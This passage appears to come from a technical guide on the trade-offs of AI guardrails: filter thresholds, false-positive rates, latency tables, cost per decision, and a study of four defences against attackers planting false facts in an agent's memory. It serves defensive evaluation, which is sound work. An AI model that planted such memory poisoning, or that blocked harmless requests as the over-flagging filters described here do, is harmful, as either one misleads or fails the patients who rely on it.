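Lowering the filter's threshold from 0.8 to 0.5 blocks about 12 more harmless requests for each extra harmful one caught. Lowering it from 0.5 to 0.2 blocks about 250 more for each. Only a better filter can both block fewer harmless requests and miss fewer harmful ones. Granite Guardian caught more than twice as many attacks as LangKit's detector while flagging the same share of harmless prompts, although IBM, which makes Granite Guardian, ran the test.

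A check that answers only yes or no has no threshold to adjust, so the developer has to rewrite its instructions to make it more or less strict. The answer also doesn't show how sure the model is. *Quantifying the Safety Tax*, by a developer writing as zihaoliu, gives the example of a question about how to "kill a zombie process", a routine task on Linux computers. The word "kill" may make the model unsure, but if it answers "unsafe", the software treats that answer as definite.

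Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, produced in partnership with NVIDIA, advises customers to favour whichever error does them less harm. It lists clinical tools among those that should accept more false positives, because a single miss can be unacceptable. That advice suits a tool for doctors, who can look elsewhere when the software refuses, but it is riskier for a chatbot that patients may use in an emergency.

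### How long a check takes

In *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025) timed guardrails on harmless prompts and on attacks. The table gives average response times in seconds for some of these guardrails.

| Guardrail | Harmless prompts | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Enkrypt AI's hosted service | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Azure | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Amazon Bedrock | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Moderation API | 0.26 | 0.28 |
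| GPT-4o as a judge | 0.97 | 1.04 |
| NeMo Guardrails with GPT-4o mini | 1.02 | 0.69 |
| Llama Guard | 1.54 | 0.96 |
| think-guard, a reasoning guard | 3.69 | 0.52 |
| GPT-4o as a judge, reasoning first | 4.30 | 4.82 |

The researchers work for Enkrypt AI, whose service was the fastest of the hosted ones. The reasoning guard took seven times as long on harmless prompts as on attacks, which is hard to explain by its design alone. Server load or prompt length may have affected the times, so the order of magnitude is more reliable than the exact figures.

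Reasoning before giving a verdict made GPT-4o more than four times slower as a judge. It raised GPT-4o's F1 score on one set of attacks from 0.82 to 0.90 but slightly lowered its score on harmless prompts that sound harmful. Gemini 2.0 Flash's score on those harmless prompts fell much more, from 0.96 to 0.82. If every prompt in that set was harmless, the scores imply that Gemini wrongly flagged about 7% of them without reasoning and 30% with it. Reasoning may help a guard apply a broker's own rules, as earlier tests suggested, but the broker should check that it doesn't also make the guard flag more harmless prompts.

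These times date from early 2025, and a faster kind of guard, the decision model, has since appeared. It takes a question and a fixed set of answers and returns a probability for each answer (Bennett, 2026, *Decision model benchmark*). Because it writes no text, the application has no generated output to wait for or pay for. TypeSafe released the first well-known decision model, Jev, in September 2026, and about ten others followed within weeks. Bennett found that the leading models were close in accuracy but differed in how sensitive they were to the wording of the question.

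Red Hat also compared Jev with its own guardrails on safety, cost and latency (Cyril, 2026, *Benchmarking AI decision models against traditional guardrails*). Red Hat offers guardrails to its customers, so it has an interest in the result, as Enkrypt AI did. A bank should use either comparison to choose which products to try, then time them on its own servers with its own messages.

A guard can be very fast if its maker designs the whole service for speed. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) reports a median of 19 to 25 milliseconds per call, and 57 to 61 milliseconds for the slowest call in ten, not counting the network. The service is fast partly because it rejects prompts over 4,096 tokens, which made up 2.1% of its traffic. In a hospital, these could include many of the prompts that contain a patient's full record.

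### One request through three checks

Suppose the patient's question about ibuprofen has to pass three checks. A pattern detector masks her record number in 5 milliseconds, the upper end of the range in Splunk's *Implementing AI Guardrails*. A moderation API then takes 0.26 seconds and a reasoning guard takes 3.69 seconds, as in the tests by Kuamr and colleagues. The main model needs another 2 seconds to write its answer.

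| Arrangement | Wait before the main model starts (s) | Answer ready (s) |
|---|---|---|
| All three in sequence | 3.96 | 5.96 |
| All three in parallel | 3.69 | 5.69 |
| Masking first, then the other two in parallel | 3.70 | 5.70 |
| Masking first, then the other two alongside the main model | 0.01 | 3.70 |

Running the checks in parallel saves little, because the reasoning guard takes most of the time. Masking first adds only 5 milliseconds, so the hospital has no good reason to skip it.

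Starting the main model alongside the guard saves 2 seconds, but the hospital pays for answers it discards. *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026) describes this arrangement for a guard that advises the main model instead of blocking, and notes that the arrangement needs somewhat more graphics memory. If the guard finds a problem, the model has to answer again with the guard's explanation, doubling the cost of that request. The average cost stays low as long as harmful requests are rare.

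Running the slow guard on fewer messages saves the most time. *What's the difference between guardrails & evaluators?*, on Hamel's Blog, suggests sending a slow judge only the borderline cases. If the moderation API gave borderline scores to 5% of messages, the other 95% would get an answer after 2.26 seconds. But any attack that the API scored as clearly safe would skip the better guard, as with the gate that Bayoumi and colleagues removed. Splunk's version avoids this by running the fastest checks first and sending whatever passes to the slower ones. It saves much less time, because nearly all traffic is harmless and so goes on to the slower checks.

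Averages don't show all of the delay that checks add. If three checks run in parallel and each is independently slow on one request in ten, at least one will be slow on 27% of requests (1 − 0.9³). The delay from checking a streamed answer is also harder to hide from users than the delay from checking the question.

Delay adds up fastest in agents, which may call many tools for one task. NVIDIA (2026), which sells hardware for this purpose, estimates that checking every message and tool call could require tens or hundreds of decisions per session. The guard in *StepGuard* (2026) took 0.6 seconds per call. With about four calls per task, it added 2.5 seconds, or 7% of the total time. A hundred such calls would add a minute, or 2 to 3 seconds with a guard as fast as Persona's.

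### The price in money and staff time

Benchmark Heaven's *Jev-class models* (2026), a small website's own test, lists prices per 1,000 decisions of $0.04 for Jev, $0.24 for GPT-5.6 Luna and $0.59 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. At these prices, a hospital that checked both the question and the answer for 10,000 requests would pay between $0.80 and $12 for the 20,000 decisions. Long medical records would cost more to check than the short texts in many tests.

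Wrongful blocks can easily cost more than that. If the 199 patients the example filter wrongly blocks each make a five-minute call instead, staff spend more than 16 hours on the phone.

A self-check that uses the main model takes relatively many tokens, because the application has to send the model the policy along with each message. In zihaoliu's test, a NeMo check raised average token use per request by 65%, from 656 to 1,084, and added negligible delay. A hospital that runs its own models also needs memory for each guard. In the tests by Zizzo and colleagues, small classifiers needed about half a gigabyte or less, while Vicuna-13b needed 26 gigabytes.

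### Four defences on an agent's memory

Most tests of a defence measure the attacks it stops. In *The Price of Safety*, Bhowmik (2026) measured the downsides of four defences when nobody was attacking. These defences protect an agent's memory, the notes it keeps from earlier conversations, against false facts that an attacker plants. In a hospital, a note might record that a patient takes a blood thinner.

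Three of the defences screen each message before the agent stores anything from it. One looks for eight text patterns typical of attacks, another blocks messages that didn't come from the user, and the third uses a language model to judge whether the message is suspicious. The fourth, a reranker, runs when the agent retrieves ten notes to answer a question. It uses a language model to judge each note and drops any judged untrustworthy.

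Each run used five long conversations, cut to 150 messages each, and 255 questions about them. Bhowmik ran every set-up three times and compared the answers with those of an undefended agent.

| Defence | Change in correct answers (points) | Extra tokens (%) | Harmless material withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text patterns | +0.7 | 0 | None |
| Source check | +0.8 | 0 | None |
| Suspicious-message check | +4.7 | 1.5 | 0.4% of messages |
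| Reranker | +0.6 | 3.0 | 2.2% of retrieved notes |
| All four | +4.7 | 4.5 | 0.4% of messages, 1.3% of retrieved notes |

No defence caused a detectable loss of correct answers, but the margins of error ran from 2.4 to 4.6 points, so the test could have missed a small loss. The gains of 4.7 points are not evidence of a benefit, because blocking one message changes the notes the agent takes afterwards. Even the source check, which blocked nothing, changed the score on one conversation by 9 points.

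The accuracy score did not reflect most of what the reranker did. It withheld at least one note on 14.9% of questions. Bhowmik and an outside reviewer examined 50 of the dropped notes and found good reason to drop only two. Another 26 were relevant to the question, and in three of those 26 cases the agent gave a wrong answer where it had previously given a right one. The reranker may have judged poorly because it saw neither the question nor the message the note was based on. A hospital could hardly accept even a few such errors if the missing note concerned a blood thinner.

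The stack added as many tokens as its checks added separately. That may not hold for stacks that block more, since the screening checks stopped only three messages per run. The source check could not have blocked anything, because the test conversations didn't record where messages came from. Bhowmik also cites a test of a different kind of defence, in which a detector's false positives cut an agent's success on harmless tasks from 69.0% to 41.5%.

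Combining the defences caused a failure that none of them had caused alone. Bhowmik's software wrapped each defence around the next, which cut off the reranker's direct access to the stored notes. The reranker needed that access, so it produced an error on every question. Bhowmik fixed this before the reported runs, but warns that the same fault could have looked like a valid result if it had not produced an error. A less obvious fault in an earlier version of the code counted a message or note as safe when a check's call to its model kept failing.

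An earlier version of the study also reported that the reranker lowered accuracy by 4.4 points. But the undefended and defended agents ran on different models, and the change of model accounted for 2.9 of those points. A developer measuring the effect of a new check should therefore change nothing else at the same time.

### Setting a threshold before the check blocks anything

Published false positive rates are a poor guide to the rate a hospital will see, because they vary with the prompts tested. Zizzo and colleagues trained a small classifier that flagged about 0.4% of harmless prompts similar to its training data and about 2.9% of harmless prompts from other sources. In tests by Kuamr and colleagues, Bedrock passed most ordinary prompts, but its score on a set of harmless role-play instructions implies that it flagged about 94% of them.

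The hospital can measure its own rate by running the new check for a few weeks without letting it block messages. The software records a score for each message but handles the message as before. These records contain patients' questions, so they need the same protection as other health data.

Unread traffic may include harmful messages. Suppose 50 of 10,000 messages are harmful, and the hospital assumes they are all harmless and sets the threshold to flag the top 50 scores. A perfect filter would flag only the harmful messages, but the hospital would count all 50 flags as mistakes. Staff therefore have to read and label the highest-scoring messages. Suppose they read the top 300 and find 40 harmful and 260 harmless ones. If the hospital can accept 100 wrongful blocks in 10,000 messages, it should set the threshold just below the hundredth-highest score among the harmless messages.

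The default threshold may be far from that point. Saha (2026), in *How To Use Decision Models for Evals*, gives the example of a model that scores every failure at 0.40 and everything else at 0.10. A threshold of 0.30 would separate them perfectly, but the default of 0.50 would catch none of the failures.

The hospital then needs to know how many harmful messages the check catches at the new threshold. Real traffic contains too few of them, so the hospital's clinicians have to write more. Public collections can help with general harms, and *Evaluating LLM guardrail configs locally with EvalHub* (Geada, 2026) describes a tool for testing a configuration on such collections. Saha recommends setting minimum precision and recall beforehand, choosing the threshold on one part of the labelled data and testing it on the rest. If no threshold meets both minimums, the hospital needs a different check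 or a milder action than blocking, such as sending the message to a nurse.

A threshold that works for ordinary traffic can fail on sensitive subjects, as it did in the test of seven safeguards. The hospital should therefore count wrongful blocks separately for questions about overdoses, suicidal thoughts and sexual health. Each group may contain few messages, which would make its measured rate less certain. If the check flags none of 300 harmless messages about overdoses, the true rate of wrongful blocks could still be as high as 1%, and with 30 messages it could be about 10%.

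If the chatbot already has other checks, the hospital should run the whole stack on the same messages and count how many harmless ones at least one check would stop. Checks that rewrite text can interact, so the hospital should test them together on a copy of the application. Once blocking is on, the hospital can keep the labelled messages and use them to retest the checks whenever a supplier updates its model.
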